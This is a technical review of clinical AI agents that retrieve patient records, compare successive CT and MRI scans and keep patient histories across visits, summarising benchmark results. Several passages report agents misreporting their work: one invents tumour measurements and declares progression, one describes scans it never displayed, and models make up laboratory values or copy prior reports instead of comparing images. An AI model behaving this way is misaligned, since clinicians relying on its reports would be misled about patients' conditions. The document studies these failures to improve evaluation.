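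In the full question set, only 21.3% of the questions on high blood pressure have the answer "yes", so an agent that always answered "no" would be right about 79% of the time. CASE scored 75.7%. It did far better than a fixed answer would on cancer and diabetes, so the search has some value, but the overall score combines questions that scans can help to answer with others that they probably can't.

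UK Biobank participants are also research volunteers who had scans on a fixed schedule. The lung clinic's agent must handle scans from two hospitals as well as letters, and CASE does not test whether a model would find either.

### Queries that wrongly come back empty

When an agent queries a FHIR server, it can miss evidence by requesting the wrong type of resource. Lee and colleagues tested this with 2,931 questions about the de-identified records of real hospital patients. Each patient had about 9,000 FHIR resources on average, and four out of five questions required at most two.

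The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, answered 50.0% of the questions correctly. It could search in several steps and write short programs to process the results. Without the programs, the same model retrieved slightly more of the necessary resources (71% instead of 68%) but answered only 20% of the questions correctly. It had the right entries among thousands of others but could not interpret them. With the other three models, all from 2025 or earlier, the best design scored between 44% and 47%. The researchers limited every model to 32,000 tokens, far less than current models can handle, so newer agents should do considerably better.

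The mistakes are still useful to know, because they come from the way hospitals store data. Three of the examples that Lee and colleagues describe are:

| Question | What went wrong | Agent's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many times did staff record output from the patient's ostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen? | The agent searched procedures, but the hospital files these entries as observations | 0 | 68 |
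| When was the breathing rate first below 23 today? | The agent used a standard code, but the hospital uses its own | No result | 2 a.m. |
| How many prescriptions for famotidine, a stomach drug, during the last stay? | The agent did not follow the link from the prescription to the separate entry with the drug's name | 0 | 1 |

In each case the agent received a normal reply and treated the absence of matches as a fact about the patient. It can't distrust every empty result, because the correct answer was empty for about 24% of the questions. But it can often distinguish a faulty search from a true absence by running a wider test query. If a search finds no breathing rate for a hospital patient on any day, the code is almost certainly wrong.

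The software can also widen a search automatically. In the myeloma study, it doubled the number of passages requested after one empty result, shortened the query to its keywords after two, and removed the date limits after three. The agent's instructions distinguished "No", meaning a document rules something out, from "Not documented", meaning the record contains nothing about it.

### How newer agents do on wider tests

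Other benchmarks cover more of a clinician's work but don't separately measure the search for evidence. Liao, Xuan and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests relied too much on tidied inputs, and they have agents work out diagnoses and treatment plans from raw hospital databases. *LongMedBench* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows patients over repeated admissions, and the CliniCARE-Bench paper describes it as a test of finding facts, reasoning about time and making clinical decisions. In *PhysicianBench*, agents also have to place orders and write documents, and the best of 13 agents completed 46% of the tasks.

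*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; updated October 2026) has the most recent results. It tested six agents on 75 tasks, including searching large clinical databases and interpreting very large pathology images. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 57.3%, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each completed 50.7%. Each agent had one attempt per task, so the lead was five tasks. CT and MRI tasks were especially difficult. The scores show that late-2026 models are still unreliable on long clinical tasks with raw data, but they don't show how often a failed search was the cause, because an agent can fail at any stage of a task.

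### What a search for "anticoagulant" misses

The invented patient's blood thinner is an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting. Suppose that gastroenterology wrote "anticoagulant stopped after GI bleed" and that cardiology later wrote "Eliquis resumed". Eliquis is a brand name for the anticoagulant apixaban. The result depends on how the agent searches:

| Search | What comes back | Apparent answer |
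|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions on the FHIR server | The drug, with its stop date | Not taking it |
| Keyword "anticoagulant" | Gastroenterology's note | Not taking it |
| Keywords "Eliquis" or "apixaban" | Cardiology's restart letter | Taking it |
| All cardiology letters since the stop date | Cardiology's restart letter | Taking it |

Keyword software usually reduces words to their stems, so a search for "anticoagulant" will also find "anticoagulation" but not "Eliquis", a brand name with a different stem. A search by meaning might find "Eliquis", because the small model may have learned that it is an anticoagulant. But if the drug appears in only one line of a passage that is mostly about the patient's heart rhythm, several passages about the bleed may rank higher and fill the results.

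Widening the search automatically when it finds nothing would not help here, because the first search finds a genuine note that seems to settle the question. Repeated retrieval could also stop at that note if the model treats a clear statement about stopping the drug as sufficient. The agent could then cite the note correctly and still give a wrong answer.

A list that links each blood thinner's class, generic name and brand names would fix this search, but it would still miss a letter in which cardiology wrote only "restarted previous medication". Searching by date is safer. Once the agent finds that a drug was stopped, it can open every later letter from the department that prescribed it, whatever the wording. For this patient, that is perhaps two or three letters. With only a year of history to cover, the agent might even read the whole record.

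None of these methods will find a letter that exists only at the other hospital. The agent should therefore tell the clinic where it looked and how recent the documents were. If it had found no record of the blood thinner being restarted, "no restart in this hospital's cardiology letters up to January 12" would be more useful than "not taking a blood thinner", because the clinic would know what was left to check and could ask the patient.

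## Comparing scans from successive visits

The agent now has three chest CTs of the patient, and the clinic wants to know whether the nodule has grown. A radiologist can often answer this in a minute or two, but it takes several steps, and a mistake in any of them can hide real growth or produce a convincing report of growth that never happened.

### From two scans to a statement of change

The agent first chooses which prior scans to compare with the current one. The latest one shows recent changes, while an older one can reveal slow growth too small to notice between consecutive visits. CASE, the small model from the previous section, learned to choose images from two visits, but many patients have had more. A sensible default is to open the latest prior scan and the oldest comparable one. For a patient in treatment, the agent also needs the scan from the start of treatment and the one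 on which the tumor was smallest, because doctors measure response against them.

The agent then has to find images with matching settings. An MRI examination consists of several series of images, called sequences, each with different settings. On a contrast-enhanced T1 sequence, tumor tissue that takes up the dye looks bright. On a FLAIR sequence, swelling looks bright as well. An agent that compares a T1 sequence from one visit with a FLAIR sequence from another will find a difference even if nothing in the patient has changed. On CT, slice thickness matters most for small nodules. If the July scan has 5 mm slices, a 9 mm nodule appears on only two or three of them, with blurred edges, so its diameter is hard to compare with one measured on 1 mm slices.

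Registration aligns two scans so that the same point in the body can be compared in both. Rigid registration only shifts and turns one scan, which suits the brain because the skull holds it in place. Deformable registration also bends the image locally, which helps in the lungs, where every breath moves the tissue. But the bending can shrink an enlarged tumor to its earlier outline and hide the growth. The agent should therefore use registration to find the matching location, but measure on the original images.

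Once the scans are aligned, the agent has to find the same lesion in both, which is easy with one nodule but harder with six of similar size. Before calling a lesion new, the agent should check the same place on the earlier scan, since the earlier reader may have missed it. It then measures the lesion, usually as the average of the longest diameter and the diameter at right angles to it, or as a volume if software can outline the lesion on every slice.

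For cancer patients in treatment, doctors turn these measurements into categories. Under the RANO criteria (Response Assessment in Neuro-Oncology) for brain tumors, the reader multiplies the two diameters of each measurable lesion and adds up the products. A complete response means that all the tumor tissue that takes up contrast has disappeared. A partial response is a fall of at least 50% in the total. Progression is a rise of at least 25% over the smallest earlier total, or a new lesion. Anything else is stable disease. The reader also considers the patient's condition and steroid dose, because steroids can make a tumor look smaller.

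Trials for most other solid tumors use RECIST (Response Evaluation Criteria in Solid Tumors), which adds up the longest diameters of up to five lesions. A partial response is a fall of at least 30% in this total. Progression is a rise of at least 20% and at least 5 mm over the smallest earlier total.

A small measurement error can change the category when the result is near a threshold, so the agent should report the measurements, the dates and the likely error along with the category to show the clinician how close the result was to the threshold.

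### Has the nodule grown?

If a nodule is roughly a sphere, its volume depends on the cube of its diameter. Growing from 8 to 10 mm multiplies the diameter by 1.25 and the volume by 1.25³, or about 1.95. If the nodule grows at a steady rate and doubles its volume every T days, then after t days the volume has multiplied by 2^(t/T). Setting this equal to (d2/d1)³, where d1 and d2 are the two diameters, and solving for T gives the volume doubling time:

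T = t × ln 2 / (3 × ln(d2/d1)) = 365 × 0.693 / (3 × 0.223) ≈ 378 days

The result depends on which scans the agent compares:

| Scans | Diameter | Increase in volume | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July 2025 | 8 to 9 mm | 42% | about 355 days |
| July 2025 to January 2026 | 9 to 10 mm | 37% | about 404 days |
| January 2025 to January 2026 | 8 to 10 mm | 95% | about 378 days |

The main guidelines set growth thresholds that allow for measurement error. The Fleischner Society, an international group of chest imaging specialists, counts an increase in average diameter of 2 mm or more as growth. Lung-RADS, the American College of Radiology's system for lung cancer screening, requires an increase of more than 1.5 mm within 12 months. If a nodule grows 1 mm every six months, both rules class each six-month change as stable but the 2 mm change over a full year as growth. An agent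 that compares each scan only with the one before it could therefore report "no significant change" at every visit for years.

The British Thoracic Society's 2015 guidelines treat a 25% increase in volume as significant and recommend further investigation, including possible biopsy, if the doubling time is under 400 days. Between 400 and 600 days, the choice between biopsy and more scans depends partly on the patient's preference. This patient's doubling time is just over 400 days if calculated from the last two scans alone, but under 400 days if calculated over the full year.

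Each six-month step also exceeds the 25% volume threshold in the table, but that threshold is meant for volumes that software has measured slice by slice. Calculating a volume from a diameter roughly triples the relative error. Reading a 9 mm nodule as 10 mm overstates its diameter by 11% and its volume by 37%. One misreading could therefore produce the whole apparent increase between two consecutive scans.

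Because of rounding alone, the doubling time could be as short as 250 days or as long as 760, since "8 mm" could mean 7.5 to 8.5 mm and "10 mm" could mean 9.5 to 10.5 mm. Readers also place the calipers differently. Suppose that two readings of an unchanged nodule differ by less than 1.7 mm in 95% of cases. A difference of 1 mm would then be unremarkable, but a difference of 2 mm would be unusual without real growth. The 9 mm reading in July makes it less likely that a single mistake explains the apparent growth.

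Choosing the wrong criteria would also give the wrong answer. Under RECIST, the nodule is stable because it has grown by only 2 mm, and progression requires growth of at least 5 mm, even though the nodule is 25% larger. Under RECIST, a lung tumor smaller than 10 mm is also not considered measurable at the start of a trial. RECIST is for judging the treatment of known cancers, and nobody has yet established what this nodule is.

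A useful report to the clinic would be: "The diameter was 8 mm in January 2025, 9 mm in July 2025 and 10 mm in January 2026. It grew 2 mm in 365 days, which just meets the usual threshold. The estimated doubling time is 378 days, but rounding alone could put it anywhere from 250 to 760 days. I recommend measuring volume on the two January scans."

### Agents at the imaging workstation

*MEDOPENCLAW and MEDFLOW-BENCH* (2026) introduces MedFlowBench, a benchmark in which agents operate the kind of software that imaging specialists use. One of its five task groups contains 139 comparisons, each between two brain MRI examinations of the same patient with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumor. The agent works in a viewer called 3D Slicer, where it can switch sequences, scroll through slices, zoom in and overlay one scan on another. It must choose one of the four RANO categories after at most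 20 rounds of tool calls.

The agent also answers six yes-or-no questions about the newer scan, such as whether it shows a new lesion. It gets credit only if it chooses the right category and correctly answers every question that can be scored for that case. A later section discusses this kind of requirement, called an evidence gate, as a general rule for testing.

| Model | Right category | Right category and evidence |
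|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 37% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 33% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 33% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 18% |
| Random choice of category | 25% | |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score for the category alone, 37%, and a different model had the best evidence-gated score, 18%. Seven of the 14 models tested scored below 25% on the category, which is the average score for picking one at random. With only 139 cases, Gemini's score (about 51 correct) is uncertain by roughly eight points either way. It is probably better than chance, but GPT-5.5 and the two Claude models are not clearly worse than Gemini.

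The models did especially poorly on new lesions. The six closed models, including models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, correctly answered the question about new measurable lesions in 20% of the scored cases on average, and the question about other new lesions in 12%. Random guessing would give 50%, so the models probably tended to answer "no" when a new lesion had appeared. Under RANO, a new lesion means progression, so this mistake can lead to a worsening patient being classified as stable.

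For these comparisons, the gate doesn't check whether the agent looked at the right slice, so an agent could pass without finding the tumor if its six answers happened to be right. The gate is stricter in the benchmark's lung tasks, which use PET/CT scans of single tumors. There the agent must also give a point inside the tumor, which the best model did in only 26% of cases. The best evidence-gated score was 14%.

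Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 73% at diagnosing a brain tumor from a single examination, with or without the evidence gate, so operating the viewer was not the only problem in comparing scans. The comparison task may also be partly unfair, because the agents received only the images and the week of each scan, while RANO also takes into account the patient's condition and steroid dose. Even an excellent reader might therefore disagree with some of the expert labels. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and those of December 2026 may do better.

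### When the agent has registration tools

For the main test, the researchers had already aligned the scans to a standard brain template. In a separate test, three models started with unaligned scans and could call registration tools to align them. The tools didn't reliably improve scores over runs on unaligned scans without them. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's score for the right category fell by 5 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell by 1 point, while their evidence-gated scores did not change. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's category score rose by 3 points, and its evidence-gated score rose by 8 points to 21%.

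Tools that outline a tumor from hand-picked starting points lowered all three models' scores for the category, but a program that finds and outlines lung tumors in a single call raised the share of tumors the models located by 24 to 35 percentage points. The difference suggests that agents have more trouble carrying out a sequence of dependent steps than deciding to use a tool.

Registration is such a sequence. The agent has to calculate the alignment, apply it to the newer scan, and overlay the result on the older scan to check it. When the researchers ran the same case ten times, the agent completed this sequence in only three runs. In some of the others, it aligned the scans but never looked at the result. In others, it overlaid a scan without first applying the alignment to it. The final images differed visibly between runs, although the scans and instructions were identical.

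One failure is a clear case of misbinding. The agent calculated one alignment for the contrast-enhanced T1 (CT1) scan and another for the FLAIR scan. It then asked the software to apply the CT1 alignment to the CT1 scan, but the software applied the FLAIR alignment instead. A list of the alignments showed the mismatch, but the agent carried on. The viewer displayed the two FLAIR scans, while the agent's written conclusion described what "the registered CT1 volumes" showed. The agent called the disease stable, whereas the expert label was complete response.

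A clinician who read only the conclusion could not have noticed this error, because the cited scans existed and belonged to the patient. A fixed software check with access to the viewer's log could detect it by comparing the names of the displayed layers with the names in the conclusion.

In another case, the agent gradually lost track of what it was comparing, although each registration step would have looked reasonable on its own. It aligned the T1 scans from the two visits, then began aligning different sequences from the same visit, and finally compared two FLAIR scans. It reported a partial response where the expert had recorded a complete one.

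### Order, direction and amount of change

Al Ghallabi, Thawkar and colleagues (2026), in *How Good are Foundation Models in Longitudinal MRI Disease Progression Reasoning?*, tested 16 models on 3,920 questions about the brain MRIs of 890 patients. The patients had brain tumors or diseases such as Alzheimer's, and each had typically been scanned three or four times. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and two radiologists checked them.

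The researchers had already aligned each patient's scans, evened out the brightness and, for tumor patients, picked slices through the center of the tumor, so the models only had to interpret the change. None of the models, which included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and older systems, answered more than 35.2% of the questions correctly.

The models usually described events in the right order, but a report can do that and still describe the disease incorrectly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.64 and 1.00 for chronology and between 0.42 and 0.74 for the direction of change, such as growth or shrinkage. Gemini 3 Flash had a perfect score for chronology but answered only 22.3% of the questions correctly.

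Even the strength in ordering may be overstated, because the chronology score measures whether the model's account keeps events in sequence. Six models answered a subset of 1,192 direct, yes-or-no style questions about the order of glioblastoma scans. They scored between 38% and 72%, and all three commercial models scored below 50%.

The same six models were much better at locating progression than at quantifying it. Four scored above 95% at locating it, and the other two scored 63.3% and 37.4%. All six scored between 9.2% and 15.5% at quantifying change, and five scored below 5% at outlining the area that had changed.

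Maksudov, Curran and colleagues (2026), in *ABRA*, separated image reading from tool use more directly. Ten models had to find an abnormality on a single chest CT and outline it in a working radiology viewer. At least 89% of their tool use was correct by the benchmark's execution score, but their scores for the result ranged from 0% to 25%. In a second version of the task, a simulated detector gave the models the abnormality's location, and their scores for the result rose to between 69% and 100%.

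The detector in that version never makes a mistake, so the higher scores show what the models could do with perfect perception. A real detector misses some nodules and mistakes some blood vessels for nodules. Even so, the gap in scores is a good reason to give the lung clinic's agent a specialized program to find and measure the nodule, and to leave the agent to select the scans, run the program and report the result.

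### Telling a comparison from a copied report

A model that receives the prior report along with the scans can write a plausible follow-up report without comparing any images. Most findings don't change between visits, so it can repeat the old text and report no change. *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* (Patel and Liu, 2026) presents BrainDiff, a model for comparing brain MRIs, along with tests of whether it uses both scans.

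Statements about change needed a new scoring method because older metrics mainly count the findings and words that two reports share. "The lesion is larger" and "the lesion is smaller" share the same finding and all but one word. On brain MRI reports, one widely used metric, RadGraph-XL F1, scored a report with the wrong change higher than a correct paraphrase in more than 99% of comparisons.

Patel and Liu's metric, Rad-Δ, labels each finding as new, worsened, improved, stable or resolved, or as having no statement of change. It then pairs the findings in the model's report with those in the radiologist's report and compares their labels. It detected simple scripted errors well but was much worse at detecting errors that a language model had written into the text. Its labels agreed closely with radiologist-checked labels on chest X-ray reports, but no radiologist has checked its labels for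 brain MRI.

To test BrainDiff, the researchers used 955 pairs of scans in which the radiologist had reported either worsening or improvement. They measured direction with the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen worsening pair gets a higher score for worsening than a randomly chosen improving pair. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. They then changed the scans and left the prior report as it was:

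| Scans given to BrainDiff | Direction AUC |
|---|---|
| Prior and current, in the right order | 0.714 |
| Prior and current, swapped | 0.409 |
| Prior scan shown twice | 0.517 |
| Current scan shown twice | 0.632 |

A model that only copied the prior report would score the same in every row. When the scans were in the wrong order, BrainDiff's AUC fell below 0.5, so it tended to report improvement as worsening and worsening as improvement, as a model that really compares the scans should. But if the direction it reported depended entirely on the order of the scans, the AUC should have fallen to about 0.286 (1 − 0.714), so BrainDiff seems to rely partly on other clues.

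The two tests with a repeated scan suggest that those clues come from the current scan and the prior report. When the model is given the prior scan twice, it has no information about the patient's current state, and its AUC is close to chance. When it is given the current scan twice, it can still compare that scan with the description in the prior report, and it keeps much of its accuracy.

Patel and Liu also trained versions of the model with fewer scans and measured how well each recognized which kinds of change were present. The score is a correlation, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

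| Input besides the prior report | Score for change presence |
|---|---|
| Both scans | 0.236 |
| Current scan only | 0.226 |
| No scans | 0.158 |
| Prior report copied without a model | 0.032 |

The model detected change nearly as well with the current scan alone as with both scans, and the difference could be chance. Even without any scans, it reached two-thirds of the full score, presumably because some diseases described in a prior report usually get worse. A good score for detecting change is therefore weak evidence that a model compares scans. The prior scan mattered more for identifying the direction of change, where the AUC was 0.714 with both scans and 0.646 with the current scan alone.

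BrainDiff recognized change better than the other systems in the study, but it still missed much of it. It caught 51% of worsened findings at the hospital that supplied training data and 26% at another site. One of the comparison models, MedGemma-1.5-4B, called nearly everything stable, so it agreed almost perfectly with the radiologists on stable cases but caught only about 1% of worsened findings. Anyone testing such a system needs separate results for patients who changed and patients who did not.

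A hospital can run the swap test on a commercial agent without retraining it. The hospital has to give each scan the other's date and labels, or the agent may put the scans back in order. If the hospital swaps the two January scans, the agent should report that the nodule has shrunk from 10 to 8 mm. If the agent still reports growth, it probably took the answer from the written reports.

### The newest trained systems

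Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) presented the model Neuro-VL-Longitudinal in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*. They trained the underlying model on nearly a million brain and head scans from the University of Michigan's health system, then on 230,000 examples that compare a current examination with a prior one. They tested it on 734 pairs of examinations.

| Multiple-choice task | Neuro-VL-Longitudinal | Best comparison model |
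|---|---|---|
| What changed in the images | 87.5% | 81.6% (GPT-5.4) |
| Whether the disease is progressing | 96.9% | 86.5% (GPT-5.4) |
| What treatment took place in between | 80.3% | 68.9% (Gemma 4) |

The models received both sets of images but not the prior report, so they could not copy from the report. The current scan alone may still reveal some of the answers, as it did for BrainDiff. GPT-5.4's scores are far higher than those of similar models on MedFlowBench, but the tasks differ a great deal. Here the models received all the slices and chose among prepared answers, whereas the agents on MedFlowBench had to find the relevant slices and apply formal response criteria. Neuro-VL-Longitudinal can't yet use tools or retrieve further records.

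MedReCo-VLM, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Vision–language Framework for Comparative Reasoning in Radiology*, covers more of the body. The researchers used more than 690,000 images, including chest X-rays, CTs, MRIs and ultrasound scans. They tried to remove test questions that a model could answer without comparing images. For example, they trained a text-only model on half of the questions and discarded any question in the other half that the model answered correctly in at least three of four attempts.

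On follow-up scans of the same patient, MedReCo-VLM was 14.5 to 46.5 points more accurate than the comparison model on chest X-rays, and 13.0 to 27.9 points more accurate across different findings on CT. The comparison models were other medical models, not the leading general-purpose ones. The improvement was large for questions about where a finding had spread or how its internal composition had changed, but only 2.0 points for questions about the size of a lesion on CT.

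Neuro-VL-Longitudinal has the same weakness. Its average error in estimating the dimensions of brain tumors was between 7.2 and 9.1 mm, depending on the direction. The invented patient's 10 mm nodule has grown by only 2 mm. These systems have become better at recognizing the kind of change, but the clinic still needs a separate measurement tool to decide whether a small nodule has grown.

### Comparisons that never took place

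Radiology reports often contain phrases such as "unchanged since the previous examination". Patel and Liu note, citing earlier research, that models trained on these reports may write such phrases even when they have received no earlier scan. An old report can also contain a comparison with a still older scan, which a model may repeat as if it were new. Patel and Liu therefore stripped the prior reports of statements about change before giving them to BrainDiff, reducing the share of reports with such statements from 85.9% to 2.5%.

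Agents can also invent measurements. In one case from *MEDOPENCLAW and MEDFLOW-BENCH*, the agent drew a box at the same screen position on slices from two visits and converted the position into coordinates, without ever measuring the tumor's edges. It then reported that the tumor had grown from 13.5 × 12.3 mm to 18.3 × 19.9 mm, an increase of about 119%, and concluded that the disease had progressed. According to the expert label, the patient had a partial response.

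A false statement in the question can have a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues showed models 320 normal brain scans and asked them to describe an abnormality such as an abscess. When the question assumed the abnormality was there and named its location, GPT-5.4 avoided inventing a serious finding in 51.4% of cases, compared with 87.7% for a neutral question. Neuro-VL, which was trained to correct false assumptions, did so in 97.3%. A clinic should therefore ask "Has the nodule changed?" rather than "How much has the nodule grown?"

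Software can catch many invented comparisons by checking the agent's log. Before the lung clinic accepts a statement about a nodule's growth, the software can check that the agent opened both scans, that the dates in the statement match the scans, and that every diameter comes from a measurement tool or a named report. A clinician can then look at the two marked images side by side, which takes far less time than searching both scans for the nodule.

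## Carrying a patient's history from one visit to the next

The agent now has three nodule measurements, their dates and an estimated doubling time. It will need them again when the patient returns, along with the kidney results and the letters about the blood thinner. It can reread the whole record at every visit or keep a shorter version to read instead. A shorter version takes less compute to read and fits more easily into the context window, but the system has to choose what to leave out before anyone knows what the next question will be.

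### What each form of history keeps and loses

The simplest choice is to keep only the last visit, which the model reads in full. There is nothing to build, since each new visit replaces the one before it. For the lung patient, this keeps the 10 mm nodule and the eGFR of 27 but discards the earlier values of 8 mm and 61, so the model can't see how fast either has changed.

A structured timeline is a table of a patient's visits. After each visit, software adds a row listing details such as diagnoses, laboratory values and treatments, and the model reads the whole table. The table preserves dates and numbers well, but explanations often don't fit into its columns. For example, a row may list a bleed and a stopped blood thinner without recording that the bleed was the reason for stopping the drug.

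A language model can condense the record into a written summary of a few paragraphs. It can write the summary from the full record each time, or save work by updating the previous summary with the newest documents. If it only updates, a detail omitted from one version is unlikely to return, because the model no longer sees the document that contained it.

Mem0, a general-purpose memory system for agents, stores short facts. A language model extracts them from each conversation, compares them with similar stored facts, and adds, changes or deletes entries. When a question arrives, a search returns the few facts that match it best. Each fact loses its surrounding text, and changing an entry can erase history. If "blood thinner restarted" replaces "blood thinner stopped after a bleed", the memory has the current medication right but no longer includes the bleed, which a doctor planning a biopsy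 would need to know about.

A-Mem stores small notes with keywords. When it adds a note, it can link the new note to related ones and revise the descriptions of older notes. A search returns the notes closest to the question. A link could preserve the connection between a patient's bleed and a stopped drug, but only if the language model identifies that connection when it writes the notes.

*When OpenClaw Meets Hospital* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps every original document and adds an index. Each patient has a folder, with a subfolder for every hospital stay, and each folder has an index page that describes each item in one sentence. When a document arrives, a language model writes its index sentence without changing the others. To answer a question, the agent reads the patient's index, chooses the relevant stays, reads their indexes, and opens the documents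 that seem useful.

This page-indexed memory discards nothing, but the agent can still miss information. In the version the researchers tested, the model that described the documents for the index received only the first 1,500 characters of each. If a cardiologist mentions restarting the blood thinner at the end of a long letter, the index may not include it, and the agent may never open the letter.

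*Traj-CoA* (2025) presents a system that combines a running summary with a shared list of events. The system splits as much as five years of records into blocks in date order and passes them along a chain of agents. Each agent reads one block and the previous agent's summary, then updates the summary and adds any new events, with their dates, to the list. A final agent reads the last summary and the complete list. The developers added the list because important early events could disappear from the summary as it passed along the chain.

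New events go at the end of the list, and the design has no step for revising old ones, so the list can include both "stopped" and "restarted", each with its date. The agents discard whatever seems unrelated to their task, in this case predicting lung cancer, so a cardiologist might need a different list from the same record.

### Eight forms of history on the same questions

In *ClinTraceBench*, Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026) compared most of these forms directly. They started with MIMIC-IV patients who had diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic kidney disease or coronary artery disease. A language model turned each patient's record into a series of conversations between patient and clinician, and software checked the conversations against the record. This produced dialogues for 385 patients, with a median of ten visits each.

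The researchers then generated 6,271 questions, such as what a patient's potassium was on a certain date. They tested DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on every question, using eight forms of the patient's history. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the summaries, which were limited to 500 tokens, and prepared the contents of both memory systems. The ranges below span the lowest to highest scores of the four models. The input length is the average for DeepSeek-V3 and includes the question.

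| History | Tokens per question | All questions | Single laboratory values | Treatment facts | Trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 5,900 | 63–71% | 78–84% | 87–97% | 26–47% |
| Retrieval (five visits) | 3,200 | 60–70% | 74–80% | 86–94% | 27–43% |
| Structured timeline | 5,500 | 58–60% | 89–92% | 51–69% | 21–41% |
| Mem0 | 1,000 | 52–56% | 49–52% | 54–73% | 30–39% |
| A-Mem | 1,900 | 51–55% | 42–49% | 44–65% | 32–38% |
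| Written summary | 700 | 46–50% | 35–36% | 35–51% | 26–34% |
| Last visit only | 800 | 42–47% | 12–16% | 14–37% | 18–35% |
| None | 100 | 8–33% | 0–1% | 1–26% | 0–33% |

Every model did best overall with the full history, and retrieval scored within four points of it. The timeline beat the full history on single laboratory values, probably because its table had less text around each number. It did far worse on treatment facts, many of which it seems to have left out. It was also hardly shorter than the full history.

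Mem0 cut the input to about a sixth, but the models then found only half of the laboratory values. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it reduced the cost of a question from about 0.4 cents with the full history to about 0.1 cents. For a clinic that asks a few questions about each patient, that saving is hardly worth the missing facts.

The trend questions asked whether a laboratory value had risen, fallen or stayed the same over two to five visits, and by how much. The models mostly failed these questions even when given every value. Averaged over the four models, the full history scored only about two points higher than Mem0. Wang and colleagues argue that short memories do badly here because they no longer contain the value from each visit, but the small difference suggests that missing values were not the main problem. An agent should therefore fetch the eGFR values with their dates and let a program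 calculate the change.

A full history in ClinTraceBench is only about 6,000 tokens long, while some of the myeloma records were more than 40 times as long. The benchmark therefore measures what is lost by shortening a history that would have fit anyway. It can't show which form of the history works best when the full record is too long to fit.

The generated conversations are also tidier than real notes, which repeat themselves, contradict each other and leave things out. The summaries may have been too short, although in a test on 20 patients, doubling the limit to 1,000 tokens lowered overall accuracy for three of the four models. All four models are older than the best ones of December 2026. A newer model might write a better memory or combine the values more reliably, but it can't recover a fact that is missing from the memory it reads.

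### Facts lost in writing and facts that arrive later

A stored history may lack a fact because the system dropped it or because the fact entered the record after the system built the history. Wang and colleagues separated these causes by planting a sentence in which a physician attributes a finding to a diagnosis, such as high creatinine to kidney disease, and then asking the models whether the physician had made that connection.

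To measure how much information is lost when the systems write their memories, the researchers planted the sentence before the systems processed the conversations. This test covered 20 patients and 19 planted sentences. With Mem0 or A-Mem, the models recovered at most one of the 19 connections (5.3%), and with the written summary they recovered none. The sample is small, but if the true recovery rate were as high as one in four, the models would recover one or none only about 3% of the time. The memories usually contained the laboratory value but not the physician's interpretation of it. Letting each model build its own memory did not help.

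To measure staleness, the researchers asked 600 questions and, for half of them, planted the sentence after building the stored histories. The models answered 87% to 94% correctly with the full history and 77% to 87% with retrieval, because both read the current text. With a timeline, summary, Mem0 or A-Mem, they answered "no" almost every time and scored about 50%, which was the best they could do because nothing they read contained the sentence. The same would happen with any stored copy that nobody refreshes.

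The difference matters when a developer tries to fix a mistake. Suppose the lung clinic's agent has no entry for the restarted blood thinner. If the agent built its memory before cardiology sent the letter, it needs a rule that updates the memory whenever a new document arrives. If it had read the letter but left out the restart, running the same process again may well produce the same gap, so it needs better instructions or a link back to the letter.

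### Questions the record cannot answer

ClinTraceBench also includes 1,500 questions about laboratory values and medications that the conversations never mention. The correct response to all of them is "insufficient information", so a program that always gave this response would score 100% on them but be useless in a clinic. This abstention score therefore means little without the scores on questions that do have answers.

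The models abstained on 88% to 99% of these questions when given only the last visit, compared with 70% to 91% when given the full history. This does not make it safer to provide only the last visit, because the same models then found at most 16% of the laboratory values that were in the record. Abstaining on almost every question is reasonable when so little of the record is available.

A longer history gives a model more material for a plausible guess. In a sample of answers from models that had the full history and should have abstained, about 54% of the real errors were specific values that the models had made up. For example, nobody measured the lung patient's eGFR in July 2025. A model given results of 61 in January 2025 and 27 a year later might report 44 for July, when it should report that the record has no result.

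The scoring software also missed some polite or wordy refusals. With more lenient scoring, the average abstention score rose from 76% to 84% for the full history and from 54% to 79% for the timeline. Abstention questions make up almost a quarter of the test, so this correction alone would raise the timeline's overall average from about 59% to 65%, almost level with retrieval.

### Tests with longer histories

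*MedLoCoMo* (2026) comes closer to the length of a difficult record. Its 100 patients, also from MIMIC-IV, have about 30 hospital stays each on average. A language model rewrote these stays as conversations, which total about 75,000 tokens per patient. Even with the whole history in its context window, GPT-5.1 correctly answered only 39.9% of the answerable questions that needed evidence from several stays, compared with 88.4% of those about a single stay.

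The researchers also gave Mem0 to Gemma 3 27B, whose context window is too small for the longest of these histories. Mem0 raised the model's accuracy on answerable questions from 33.9% to 42.6%, but keyword search raised it almost as much, to 41.3%. Mem0 helped much more with abstention, raising the model's score on unanswerable questions about a single stay from 33.3% to 87.7%, while keyword search left it at 33.5%. A version of Mem0 that could only add facts, not change or delete them, reached 41.1% on answerable questions, so the ability to revise old entries made little difference in this test.

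*ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, mostly small or inexpensive ones, on 1,500 multiple-choice questions about clinical decisions, using real notes and results from 976 pregnancies at a Chinese hospital. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 79.1% correctly when given only the relevant evidence, 68.7% with the full history and 67.1% with only the records from the day of the decision.

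The most recent visit was therefore much more useful than in ClinTraceBench. One reason may be that the questions concern decisions due that day. Real notes also tend to repeat earlier findings, which generated conversations may not do. A hospital can't assume either result applies to its own records without testing.

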